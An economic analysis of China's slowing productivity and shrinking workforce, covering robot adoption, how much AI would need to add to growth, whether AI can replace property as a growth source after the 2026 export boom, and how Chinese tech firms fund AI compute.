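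The World Bank's *China's Productivity Slowdown and Future Growth Potential* (2020), by Loren Brandt, John Litwack and colleagues, used growth accounting to measure how much of China's growth extra workers and capital don't explain. It found that this part, called total factor productivity growth, fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% a year from 2009 to 2018.

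*Decomposing China's Economic Growth from 2012 to 2022*, by Giesecke and Peng (2026), estimates that efficiency grew faster than that, by 3.6% a year between 2012 and 2017 and 2.8% a year between 2017 and 2022. (This is Xiujian Peng of Victoria University in Melbourne, not CICC's Peng Wensheng.) Giesecke and Peng use a model of 157 Chinese industries to work out which changes in technology and tastes would have produced the official data on spending, trade, wages and employment. Then they run the model again with those changes as inputs to see how much growth each one caused. *Beyond Demographics*, Liao's growth-accounting essay on Substack, puts efficiency growth at an average of 2.2% a year for 2013 to 2023.

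Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the capital stock, which nobody observes directly. In Giesecke and Peng's model, it grew 3.9% a year in the second period, while Liao puts its growth at 8.3% a year over his decade. With Liao's capital growth, Giesecke and Peng's 2.8% estimate would drop to about 0.7%. Their model also produces total growth of only 23.1% for 2017 to 2022, compared with the official 29.2%. The slowdown is better established than any of these figures.

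The IMF (2026) expects China's growth to fall from 5.0% in 2025 to 3.4% in 2030. Poor countries can raise productivity quickly by adopting machines and methods developed elsewhere, and the IMF thinks growth will slow partly because China is running out of these as it nears the technological frontier. Liao thinks China still has room to catch up, because its workers produce about $20 an hour, compared with $50 to $80 in rich countries. Both could be right, since China's battery makers have nobody left to copy, while many of its farms and service firms are decades behind.

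The IMF also blames debt-financed state investment and badly targeted industrial policy. If a bank lends a billion yuan to a factory in a glutted industry, the loan might add 20 million yuan a year to output, when the same loan to a logistics firm would have added 80 million. Capital grows by the same amount, but output grows only a quarter as much, so measured productivity falls even though no technology has got worse. The *Annual Consultation Report China 2025* (2026) from AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and South-East Asia, similarly argues that official incentives have caused over-investment in a few sectors, and that more disciplined industrial policy could raise productivity.

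The weak competition that the IMF criticizes involves barriers to entering service industries, unequal treatment of state and private firms, and failing companies that don't close. These problems can exist alongside the price wars China is known for, because carmakers can compete fiercely while a state-owned service company faces hardly any rivals.

Continuum Economics' *Can Tech and Productivity Cushion China's Long-Term Growth Slowdown?* forecasts that falling returns on capital will outweigh any gains from better technology. AI can help as catch-up growth ends, because it gives firms a new technology to adopt. It does much less to correct misallocated capital, because firms that depend on subsidised credit have little reason to become more efficient.

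### What fewer workers have cost so far

Victoria University's *With a shrinking population, China needs new drivers of growth* (2026), Peng and Giesecke's summary for general readers, says demographic change reduced growth by 3.8 percentage points after 2017, which is a total for the five years to 2022. The paper itself gives 3.7 points, or about 0.75 a year.

Ageing caused only part of the 3.6% fall in employment over those five years, which happened even though the population was still growing slightly. The main cause was a 3.4% fall in the share of people over 15 who work or look for work. Ageing lowers that share by adding pensioners. But the share of people working or looking for work who had a job also fell, by 0.8%, and this rise in unemployment during a pandemic had little to do with age.

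In the same model, a shift from labour towards capital accounts for 6.0 points of growth over the same five years, which more than offsets the loss of workers. Machines may explain only part of that shift. Giesecke and Peng infer it partly from the share of wages in GDP, not from a count of machines, so spending on little-used industrial parks could contribute to it as well as spending on robots. Investment was also rising in those years, and it is now falling.

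### When scarce workers make machines pay

Ageing can encourage automation by making workers more expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, build a model in which a firm automates a task if

wage ÷ worker's output relative to a machine's > cost of renting the machine

Suppose a worker costs 90,000 yuan a year and does as much as a machine that costs 100,000. The firm keeps the worker. If a labour shortage pushes the wage up to 110,000 yuan, the firm buys the machine. It would also buy the machine if the wage stayed at 90,000 and the machine's cost fell to 80,000.

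Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that workers under about 55 matter most because they do most of the manual work in factories. To test this, they compared countries' robot adoption between 1993 and 2014 with their ageing, measured as the rise in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. A rise of ten percentage points was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of three over the period. Ageing explained about 35% of the differences in robot adoption between countries.

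Automation could also affect ageing, for instance if countries with many robots attract fewer young immigrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the analysis using only the ageing predicted by past birth rates, and got a very similar result. They also found that current and future ageing predicted robot adoption but past ageing did not, as one would expect if firms plan ahead. In the United States, areas that aged faster had more companies that install robots.

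These results support the idea that ageing leads to automation, but they are about factories. Ageing had no such effect on the use of computers, so the study gives no reason to expect that a shortage of young people will bring AI into offices. Automation may also not fully make up for the lost workers. The earlier version, *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), notes that ageing could raise or lower overall productivity, although it predicts a rise in the industries easiest to automate.

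### Robots in Chinese factories

China had about 2 million industrial robots at work in 2024, according to *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. China installed another 354,000 in 2025, 20% more than the year before and 59% of the world total, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Electronics firms bought the most, at 96,400. Carmakers bought 38% more than in 2024, and metal and machinery firms 44% more, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow 5% to 10% a year until 2029.

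The International Federation of Robotics used to rank China third in the world for robots per worker, with 470 per 10,000 manufacturing workers, a figure that Yicai Global's *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline* repeats. After China's National Bureau of Statistics updated its labour data, the federation put the 2024 figure at 166, which ranks China 22nd, according to Demaitre (2026) in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*. The United States has 307, Japan 446, Germany 449 and South Korea 1,220.

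The revision implies that China has about 122 million manufacturing workers, several times as many as the old figure implied. Liao's optimism rests partly on the old ranking. But low robot density also means that China has a lot of room to automate, and it is automating quickly. Its robot density rose 17% in 2024, or by about 2.4 robots per thousand manufacturing workers. The average country in Acemoglu and Restrepo's study took more than a decade to add that many per thousand workers, though the study also counted workers in mining, construction and utilities.

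Ageing alone can't explain such a fast increase if its effect in China is close to their estimate. In 2025, robot installations fell by 19% in Japan, 8% in Germany and 1% in South Korea, which all have old populations, and rose by 15% in India, which has a young one. Year-to-year demand for robots depends more on whether car and electronics companies are building factories than on ageing. In China, cheap domestic machines and government support probably matter more than a shortage of workers.

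Even at this rate, factory robots can replace only some of the missing people. If the 851 million people aged 16 to 59 decline by 0.8% a year, China loses nearly 7 million of them annually. If each of the 354,000 new robots did the work of five people, they would replace fewer than 2 million, and some only replace older robots. Software, other machines and better management would have to make up for most of the rest.

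### The supply of new ideas

Fewer people also means fewer inventors. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what happens if the population shrinks indefinitely. His answer depends on this equation:

$\dot{A}/A = \alpha N^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$

*A* is the stock of ideas, which determines productivity, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. *N* is the number of people producing ideas, and *α* measures how good they are at it. The exponent *λ* allows for researchers partly repeating each other's work. Doubling their number doubles the rate of progress if *λ* is 1, and less than doubles it if *λ* is lower. *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows.

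A growing number of researchers can offset the increasing difficulty. If the number instead falls at a constant rate *η*, growth fades towards zero and the stock of ideas levels off at

final stock ÷ present stock = $(1 + \beta g / \lambda\eta)^{1/\beta}$

where *g* is the present growth rate. Suppose ideas grow 2% a year now, the number of researchers falls 1% a year, *λ* is 1 and *β* is 3, which is close to an estimate for the American economy by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues. The stock of ideas then levels off at about 1.9 times its present size. If productivity rises in proportion, living standards less than double and then stagnate, while the population keeps shrinking.

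For China this is a distant problem. Ideas cross borders, so the relevant *N* is closer to the number of researchers in the world than to the number in China. China's own supply of graduates will also keep growing until the mid-2030s. The model is more useful for working out what happens when machines do research, because *N* then becomes the combined effort of people and machines.

With the same values of *λ* and *β*, research effort has to grow 3% a year to keep productivity growing at 1%. If people do 90% of the research and their number falls 1% a year, machine effort has to grow by 39% in the first year. Once machines do half of the research, their effort has to grow by only 7%. Computing power has been growing much faster than either rate. The calculation is too optimistic if some steps can't be automated, such as waiting for the results of a drug trial, because those steps would then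 limit how fast research can go. Chinese laboratories also have to divide a limited supply of chips between research and paying customers.

### How much AI would have to add

The productivity growth needed to offset a shrinking workforce is

labour's weight in production × annual fall in the workforce

Liao gives labour a weight of 0.57 and assumes that the workforce will shrink by 0.8% a year, which lowers annual growth by 0.46 percentage points. But he bases the 0.8% on the decline in the total population. In the low-birth scenario he cites, the population falls from 1.4 billion to 1.172 billion by 2050 and the working-age share falls from 70% to 60%. The working-age population would then fall from 980 million to about 703 million, or 1.3% a year.

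| Annual fall in workforce | Extra productivity growth needed per year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.29 points | 2.9% |
| 0.8% | 0.46 points | 4.7% |
| 1.3% | 0.74 points | 7.7% |

In Giesecke and Peng's model, where a smaller workforce also discourages investment, the gain needed is about a third larger. Later retirement makes the task easier, adding 0.2 points a year to growth between 2025 and 2030 by the IMF's estimate. Getting back to 5% growth would be much harder than offsetting the missing workers, because on the IMF's forecast it would take another 1.6 points a year by 2030.

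The best-known pessimistic estimate of AI's effect is for the United States. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) multiplies 4.6%, the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect within ten years, by 14.4%, the average cost saving. This gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, less than a quarter of the lowest gain required in the table.

Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on experiments with early chatbots. AI can now do far more, but his method can still be used to estimate what China would need. If AI cut costs by 25% wherever firms used it, it would have to reach about 19% of the economy within ten years to offset a workforce shrinking by 0.8% a year, and 31% to offset one shrinking by 1.3%. Using AI in offices, software and online shopping might be enough to reach 19%, but reaching 31% would probably require using it in factories, farms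 or hospitals as well.

The gains from AI at individual firms can be large but uneven. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), by Lu Fang, Zhe Yuan and colleagues, describes randomised experiments at a large cross-border online retailer, which added generative AI to seven parts of its service. Sales rose by as much as 16.3% in one and not at all in others, with no change in prices or other inputs. Some of the extra sales may have come at the expense of other shops. An economy doesn't grow when sales only move from one shop to another, and China's households are reluctant to spend more.

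Forecasters differ on how much of this will show up in China's growth. Liao expects productivity to grow about 1% a year over the next 25 years, roughly South Korea's rate since 1995, and thinks AI could raise this to 2% or 3%. Even 1% would be enough to offset the loss of workers in every row of the table. But that 1% includes gains from all sources, and it is less than half the rate he gives for the past decade. Allowing for slower productivity growth and fewer workers, he forecasts economic growth of close to 3% a year. If the workforce shrinks by 1.3% a year, the same calculation gives about 2.7%.

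The IMF says AI could raise growth if China reforms, but doesn't rely on this in its main forecast. Chinese officials told the IMF that they expect technology to speed up productivity growth and better education to offset the smaller workforce. They are aiming for average growth of about 4.2% until 2035. Peng and Giesecke doubt that automation and robotics will be enough to make up for fewer workers.

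### Cheap labour, lost wages and care work

Low wages make automation less profitable. A program that saves an employee five hours a month is worth 200 yuan a month to a firm that pays 40 yuan an hour, and 1,000 yuan to one that pays 200. Wages in China aren't rising fast enough to change this soon. The IMF reports that average pay outside the private sector rose 2.8% in 2024, and high youth unemployment gives employers plenty of applicants.

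Yet Chinese factories bought a record number of robots in 2025. Price wars have made many machines cheap, so low wages slow automation less in China than in other countries with similar pay. Low wages are probably a bigger obstacle to AI software in small firms, where the time it saves is worth little and a manager has to take time to learn it.

A second objection is that people who lose their jobs to machines spend less. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that as countries aged, workers' share of income fell in the industries best suited to automation. Firms may save the profits, and weak spending is already a problem in China. Giesecke and Peng estimate that greater caution among households and the government took 1.0 percentage point off growth between 2017 and 2022.

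How serious this is depends on timing. Nobody loses a wage when a robot replaces a retiring welder, but a household loses income it was counting on when a firm uses AI to avoid hiring graduates. China will need automation to replace retiring workers in the 2030s, but with about one in six young job-seekers out of work in October 2026, it now risks too much automation that replaces new hires. The government could offset the lost spending by taxing the profits from automation and raising pensions, which would also help with the costs of ageing.

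Care for the elderly is especially hard to automate, and demand for it grows as the population ages. Industrial robots repeat precise movements in spaces designed for them, whereas a carer may have to lift a frail woman out of bed in a small flat, notice that she hasn't eaten, and persuade her to take her medicine. AI can handle records and watch for falls, but that saves only part of a carer's time.

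If care work doesn't become more productive, economic growth slows as more people work in care. Suppose productivity rises 3% a year everywhere else and not at all in care. With 5% of workers in care, average productivity grows by 2.85%, and with 15% it grows by 2.55%. That 0.3-point difference is as large as the drag from a workforce shrinking by 0.5% a year. Families in China do much of this work unpaid, so some of the extra care will come from daughters leaving their jobs rather than from a growing care industry.

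Beijing hopes that robots will eventually do more than factory work. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 steers AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). A robot that could safely bathe a patient would do more to show that robots can make up for a shrinking workforce than another million welding arms would.

### Data that would settle the matter

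China publishes too little detail to show whether AI is raising productivity. The IMF complains that quarterly output figures cover only broad sectors and that many of the price adjustments are crude. If China published output, hours worked and AI use for each industry, economists could check whether productivity grows faster in the industries that use AI most after they adopt it. They would also need to track the firms that lose customers, which experiments inside a single company can't do.

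Forecasts from before AI became widespread offer a rough baseline. *Revising down the rise of China* (Rajah and Leng, 2022) projected growth of about 3% by 2030 and 2% by 2040, and Bruegel's *Can Chinese growth defy gravity?* (2023) projected 2.4% by 2035. Faster growth would be encouraging only if it came from productivity rather than another export boom or a burst of borrowing, and if independent estimates agreed with the official figures.

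Wage data would help to show why firms automate. If pay for manual work rises quickly in the provinces that are losing young people, and firms there then install more robots, ageing is pushing firms to automate, as Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. If robots spread just as fast where wages are flat, subsidies and falling machine prices are the more likely cause, and installations could drop when the subsidies end.

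For care, the most useful figure would be the hours that paid carers and relatives spend on each person over 80. For AI and robots to make up for fewer workers, those hours would have to fall without old people's health getting worse.

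## Whether AI can replace property as a source of growth

During China's property boom, local governments sold land to pay their bills, builders hired tens of millions of people, and households put their savings into flats. Macquarie, an Australian bank quoted by WealthBriefingAsia, estimates that about 85% of households' gains from rising property prices have disappeared since 2021. If AI and other new industries can replace property, tax revenue, wages and household wealth should recover, and chips and researchers will be easier to pay for. Otherwise, spending on AI will have to compete with pensions and old debts for money from a weakening economy.

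### What property lost and new industries gained

The most detailed comparison of old and new industries is Rhodium Group's *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth* (Tian, Wright and Feng, 2026). It uses *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from the others and what it sells to final users (households, governments, foreign customers and firms that are investing). Suppose a mill sells a builder 300 yuan of steel and the builder sells the finished flat for 1,000 yuan. *Final demand* is 1,000 yuan, which includes the steel. *Total output* is 1,300 yuan, because it counts the steel and the flat separately.

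In November 2025 the National Bureau of Statistics published tables for 2023 with new figures for electric vehicles, batteries and the power sector, but not for AI or robotics. Tian and colleagues therefore estimated AI from other sources. They took software output and spending on AI infrastructure from government agencies and industry associations, then added investment by chip designers and chip factories. They estimated this investment from listed companies' accounts, scaled up by market share. If listed companies with 40% of sales invested 20 billion yuan, for example, the estimate for the whole industry would be 50 billion.

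| Billion yuan | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property and housing construction | 21,091 | 15,455 | −5,636 |
| Traditional infrastructure | 5,272 | 5,202 | −70 |
| Petrol and diesel vehicles | 2,931 | 2,574 | −357 |
| **All traditional industries** | 29,293 | 23,231 | −6,062 |
| Electric vehicles, their factories and chargers | 2,722 | 3,953 | +1,231 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1,167 | 1,294 | +127 |
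| Solar | 1,044 | 539 | −505 |
| Power construction | 1,290 | 1,402 | +112 |
| AI | 790 | 1,264 | +474 |
| Robotics | 201 | 329 | +128 |
| **All new industries** | 7,213 | 8,781 | +1,568 |

The traditional industries shrank from about 23% of GDP to 17%, while the new ones grew from 5.5% to 6.3%. Tian and colleagues put the loss at around six times the gain, but their totals make it about four times in yuan (6,062 ÷ 1,568) and about eight times in shares of GDP (5.9 points ÷ 0.7). The two ratios differ because GDP grew by 8% over the two years, so an industry had to grow by 8% just to keep its share. The ratio in yuan better measures how much demand disappeared.

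Electric vehicles account for nearly four-fifths of the new industries' gain, and Tian and colleagues think that sector has probably passed its fastest growth. AI grew by 60% in two years, but its gain was only a twelfth of property's loss.

That comparison will improve as property shrinks, because the same percentage fall in a smaller sector removes less output. The table below assumes that property keeps shrinking by 14% a year, its average rate between 2023 and 2025.

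| AI's annual growth | First year in which AI adds more than property loses |
|---|---|
| 26%, as in 2023–2025 | 2031 |
| 50% | 2029 |
| 100% | 2027 |

By 2031 property would be about two-fifths of its 2025 size, so its decline would have closed half the gap. The decline may also be faster than the table assumes. Property investment fell 17.2% in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and the official figures for 2026 are worse.

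### How far to trust the comparison

Tian and colleagues measure property by final demand but measure most of the new industries by total output plus investment, which counts some goods twice. They also do not deduct imported AI chips. Both choices make the new industries look bigger than they are.

Tian and colleagues, however, define AI narrowly. Their definition includes software, but their hardware figure for 2025, 408 billion yuan, can't cover much of what China sells to foreign data centres. Yicai's *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China's GDP Growth* (2026), by Lu Zhe of Soochow Securities, counts 1.5 trillion yuan of AI-related exports in the first four months of 2026 alone. Calcalist's *The AI boom is giving China's economy a powerful new boost* (2026) cites Chinese economists who put the AI sector at about 17% of GDP, compared with 0.9% on Tian and colleagues' figures.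 The higher number presumably includes a large part of the electronics industry and many firms that supply or use AI.

All the figures are also in current prices. Battery production more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but its value rose by only 25%. The value of solar production fell by 38%, although factories made more panels. Real GDP includes the extra batteries and panels, but firms pay wages and taxes in yuan, so current prices are the right measure for assessing who will fund AI.

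These problems probably don't change the result. Even if AI had gained five times as much as Tian and colleagues estimate, the new industries together would have gained 3.5 trillion yuan, far less than the 6.1 trillion the old ones lost.

Getting back to 5% growth would take more than cancelling that loss. Tian and colleagues calculate that investment would have to supply at least 2 percentage points of growth every year. Even if property stopped shrinking, the new industries other than electric vehicles would have to expand about sevenfold in five years to do this alone. In 2026 they would need 2.8 trillion yuan of investment on top of the 2.3 trillion they attracted in 2025. Tian and colleagues think AI or robotics might grow that fast for a year or two, but they don't think all the new industries could do so for five years.

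Even if AI replaced all the output lost from property, households would still feel the difference. Construction and property employed 87 million people in 2023. Among the listed companies Tian and colleagues surveyed, the median chip firm had 830 employees and the median cement firm 20,174. Average pay was three times as high at the chip firms, but the cement firm's wage bill would still be about eight times larger. Citi's *China Second-Half Outlook* (2026) forecasts that AI will lift production and exports but do little for household demand. A real recovery in property would also miss most Chinese homeowners if, as Nomura's Lu Ting argues in Caixin Global, it is confined to Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, where AI money and talent are concentrated.

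### The export boom of 2026

AI has become more important to China's growth since Tian and colleagues published their study in January 2026. Miao (2026) reports in *中国11月出口再涨30%，“AI投资热”还将带动多久？* that exports rose 23.4% in dollar terms in the first eleven months of the year, compared with 5.4% in 2025. In November they were 30.2% higher than a year earlier. Exports of chips and computers, the goods most directly tied to AI, doubled from a year earlier to $72.6 billion that month and accounted for 11.1 percentage points of the increase.

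Capital Economics' *AI now a key driver of growth* attributes more than half of China's quarter-on-quarter growth in the second quarter, directly or indirectly, to AI-related activity, but warns that it is difficult to be precise. The quarter was weak, with industry and construction together growing only 3.0% from a year earlier, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Second Quarter* (2026). If the whole economy grew by, say, 0.7% from the first quarter to the second, half of that would be 0.35 percentage points. A contribution that small can be a large share of growth because the rest of the economy is growing slowly.

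Other estimates for 2026 are expressed in percentage points of annual growth, and most are much lower.

| Source | What it counts | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Yicai | AI investment minus AI imports | 0.3 points |
| Yicai | The AI industry and its effects on other industries, from input-output data | 0.4 to 0.5 points |
| Caixin Global | Capital spending on AI, including data centres and power grids | about 0.3 points |
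| Calcalist | AI-related exports in current prices, January–April | 1.1 points |

The export figure is the highest because it doesn't subtract imports or adjust for price rises. Suppose a Chinese factory imports 70 yuan of chips and sells the finished server abroad for 100. Exports rise by 100 yuan, but GDP rises by only 30. If all prices then double, the same server adds 200 yuan to exports and 60 to GDP in current prices, but real GDP doesn't change because the factory still makes one server.

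Both effects were strong in 2026. Chips and computers accounted for 50.5% of export growth and 47.5% of import growth in the first five months, according to Yicai's *China’s Trade Growth Is Riding the Global AI Wave* (2026). Caixin's *Why China’s Export Boom Isn’t Contributing More to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that trade supplied only 15.3% of first-quarter economic growth, although exports rose 14.7%. The trade surplus in dollars shrank.

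The trade surplus recovered later, and Caixin's *11月出口同比高增30.2% 集成电路出口额高位回落* (2026) says it set a record for the first eleven months. But the yuan figures in Xinhua's *China's foreign trade climbs 20.8 pct in first 11 months* (2026) imply that exports grew by about 4.4 trillion yuan and imports by about 4.1 trillion, so the surplus rose by roughly 0.3 trillion yuan, or 0.2% of annual GDP. Higher oil prices explain some of the increase in imports, so AI's contribution was probably larger.

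The value of China's chip exports in November was up 122% on a year earlier, but the number of chips was up only 2.2%, so nearly all the growth came from higher prices, as in June. Higher prices do little for real GDP, but they raise profits and tax revenue. In the first four months of the year, China's chip export prices rose faster than its chip import prices, and Chinese makers of memory chips have done especially well. But China is a large net importer of chips, and its data centre operators have to pay the higher prices too. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) reports that chip imports from January to July cost $362 billion, 58% more than a year earlier, for only about 8% more chips.

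### What a slowdown in American spending would do

Much of the demand for AI hardware starts in the United States. Calcalist says that about a quarter of American AI investment goes to foreign companies, mostly in Asia. According to Oxford Economics research described by Jiang (2026), China gains through Asian supply chains despite Washington's restrictions. American data-centre projects planned or under way are worth roughly $2 trillion, and equipment such as chips and servers makes up as much as three-quarters of the cost.

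China's export growth could slow sharply even if American spending never fell, because growth depends on how much spending rises each year. In July the bank UBS expected the big American cloud companies to raise their capital expenditure by 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. For every $100 they spent in 2026, they would spend $125 in 2027 and $132.50 in 2028, so the annual increase would drop from $25 to $7.50.

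Forecasters disagree about when this will happen. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend 60% more in 2027 than in 2026. But CFi.CN's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026) reports that in December Bloomberg Intelligence cut its 2027 to 2030 capital spending forecast for specialised AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave by about 40%, citing problems with financing and infrastructure.

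Feng Lin, a research director at a Chinese credit-rating agency, told Miao that an American index of semiconductor shares usually moves about four months ahead of China's chip exports. The index was 157% higher than a year earlier in June, and 41% higher in November. Feng thinks the index could be falling year on year at some point in 2027, and that chip exports could slow soon after.

At November's pace, China's exports of chips and computers are worth about 4% of GDP a year. If they fell by a fifth, China would lose sales worth 0.8% of GDP, but it would also import fewer parts. If imported parts make up 60% of the value, the direct loss would be about 0.3% of GDP, enough to cancel a year's growth from AI investment, by the lower estimates. Layoffs, cancelled factories and falling share prices would add to the loss.

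An American slump could also make chips harder for China to get. Chatham House suggests that Washington might respond to a crash with new export controls on advanced semiconductors, and China would then lose both export income and compute. Without new controls, weaker American demand should make chips cheaper for everyone else.

The IMF's October forecasts assume that demand for AI will moderate, according to Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). In an IMF scenario where AI investment pays off better than expected, China's GDP would be 0.7% higher by 2029 than in the main forecast, according to China Securities Journal's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). Spread over three years, that adds a little over 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, which is small compared with the property slump.

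### How much other countries will buy

AI hardware is only part of the export boom. About 19 of November's 30 percentage points of export growth came from other goods, including cars, so China is vulnerable to trade barriers as well as to a fall in AI spending. From 2010 to 2023, net exports contributed nothing to China's growth on average, while investment supplied 40% of it, according to Yicai's *The Year Ahead for the Chinese Economy*. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva doubts that China can keep relying on net exports as it did in 2025. Rhodium Group calculates that the United States, Germany, Indonesia and France would be among the biggest losers if China's exports kept rising at their recent rate, so they have good reason to resist.

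The European Union began limiting imports of Chinese hybrid cars with quotas in December 2026. China exported 44.7% more cars in November than a year earlier, and Feng suspects that manufacturers were rushing to ship them before the quotas began. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down two sets of tariffs in February, and Chinese exports there were up 40.2% in November. Feng expects a trade agreement, but a future administration or a new law could bring tariffs back.

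Trade barriers could do more damage than an AI slowdown. At November's pace, a 10% fall in exports other than chips and computers would cost China sales worth about 2% of GDP a year. China also makes most of the parts in its cars and batteries, so foreign suppliers would bear less of the loss. American cloud companies badly need servers and components, which gives Washington a reason to spare AI hardware from tariffs. Europe has much less reason to spare Chinese cars because it has a car industry to protect.

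### AI's part in American growth

American companies spent about ten times as much on data centres in 2025 as Chinese companies did, according to a Rhodium Group estimate cited by BOFIT. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in information-processing equipment grew at 37.4% (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). That is roughly four times Lu Ting's estimate for China.

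But American companies import much of their hardware. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. Economists also disagreed about AI's contribution to growth in 2025, mostly over whether to subtract imports. Gizmodo reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of third-quarter growth that year to AI-related investment, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs called the contribution to the year's growth "basically zero". Capital Economics attributes about a third of American growth over the past year to AI.

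China also imports chips for its data centres, but it earns some of the money back by exporting hardware. Dean Baker argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that the AI boom in the United States also draws builders and equipment away from other projects, and Rainey says in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) that data centres have squeezed out home building. The property slump has left China's builders with less to do, so the same amount of AI construction spending should add more to output there than in America.

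The United States can rely on its companies to keep spending, and its consumers are still buying. Baker attributes much of that consumer spending to rising share prices. Chinese households have lost much of their property wealth and AI has not replaced it, so if AI slowed, China would have less than the United States to support its growth.

### Figures due in 2027

Spending plans from the American cloud companies will give the earliest warning. Zhan Yubo, an economist at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, told Miao that global AI spending would probably still grow in 2027, even if much more slowly. Zhan suggests watching for more cautious orders for computing hardware and for investors avoiding young AI companies. Orders still looked strong in late 2026. Wang Shengyang, head of the Chinese chip maker Novosense, said his company had AI-related orders for more than half a year ahead.

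Wang also expects 2027 to be the first year of large-scale AI construction in China. If he is right, domestic investment could sustain total growth as American demand slows and chip exports weaken. If investment in information services slowed along with exports, China's AI boom would look like a by-product of America's.

Chip prices will probably fall at some point, and the number of chips exported will then matter more than their value. Rising volumes would mean that Chinese factories had won lasting business. If volumes stayed flat, most of the 2026 boom would have come from temporarily high prices.

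At the rate of decline in the study, property would shrink by about 1.9 trillion yuan in 2027, and AI would have to grow by roughly that much to offset the loss. Tax revenue and wages would still have to rise before governments and households had more to spend on AI. If both kept stagnating while AI output doubled, AI would have replaced property in the GDP figures but not as a source of income for most of the country.

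## Whether China's technology companies can pay for the computing

AI earns far less in China than property used to, so the companies building it have to pay for chips and data centres with profits from other businesses, or with money from lenders and shareholders. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) gives the most detailed account of where this money comes from. It covers 13 firms: the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; Huawei; the three big state telecom companies; the AI laboratories Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) and MiniMax; and four data-centre operators.

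Rhodium Group expects capital expenditure on AI to rise 103% in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and to reach $193 billion in 2027. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, isn't among the 13 firms but accounts for more of the 2026 increase than any other company.

### How large the spending is

The table compares the 2026 figures with American ones. The American revenue figure covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

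| 2026 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI capital expenditure | $139 billion | about $800 billion |
| Share of GDP | about 0.65% | about 2.5% |
| Annual recurring revenue from AI models | $10.7 billion | $105 billion |
| Revenue as a share of capital expenditure | 7.7% | 13% |

AI will make up only 1.5% to 2% of China's total investment even in 2027, according to Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study. As a rough check, if investment equals 40% of GDP, 932 billion yuan is about 1.6% of total investment. China can easily afford this as a country, but a few companies have to find most of the money.

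Late in 2025, Goldman Sachs expected China's leading internet companies to invest a little over $70 billion in 2026. Lee reports that this was 15% to 20% of the American forecast at the time. Rhodium's figure covers more companies and is twice as high, but is still 15% to 20% of American spending because American companies raised their plans too. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the New York Times that Chinese technology companies seem to be "running on a treadmill that's speeding up" (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*).

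The credit-rating agency Moody's gives a similar figure for 2026 but a lower one for 2027. It expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend $140 billion to $165 billion in each year, compared with more than $785 billion by six American companies in 2026 (Caixin, 2026).

Some of the extra money only covers higher prices. Alibaba attributes its rising capital spending partly to more expensive chip components, and ByteDance raised its budget when memory prices went up. If equipment prices rise by 25%, a company that doubles its spending gets only 60% more equipment.

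### What customers pay

Of the $10.7 billion in annual recurring revenue, ByteDance earns about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Moonshot $1 billion, MiniMax $0.8 billion and DeepSeek $0.5 billion, according to Huxiu. Low prices explain much of the gap with the United States. A standard task costs between 4 and 50 cents on most leading Chinese models, but $2 to $4 on Anthropic's best ones.

Consumers pay least of all. More than 200 million people use ByteDance's chatbot Doubao every day, but it earns less than 1 million yuan a day. ByteDance's $4 billion a year is more than 70 million yuan a day, so nearly all of it must come from elsewhere, probably from businesses that pay to use its models.

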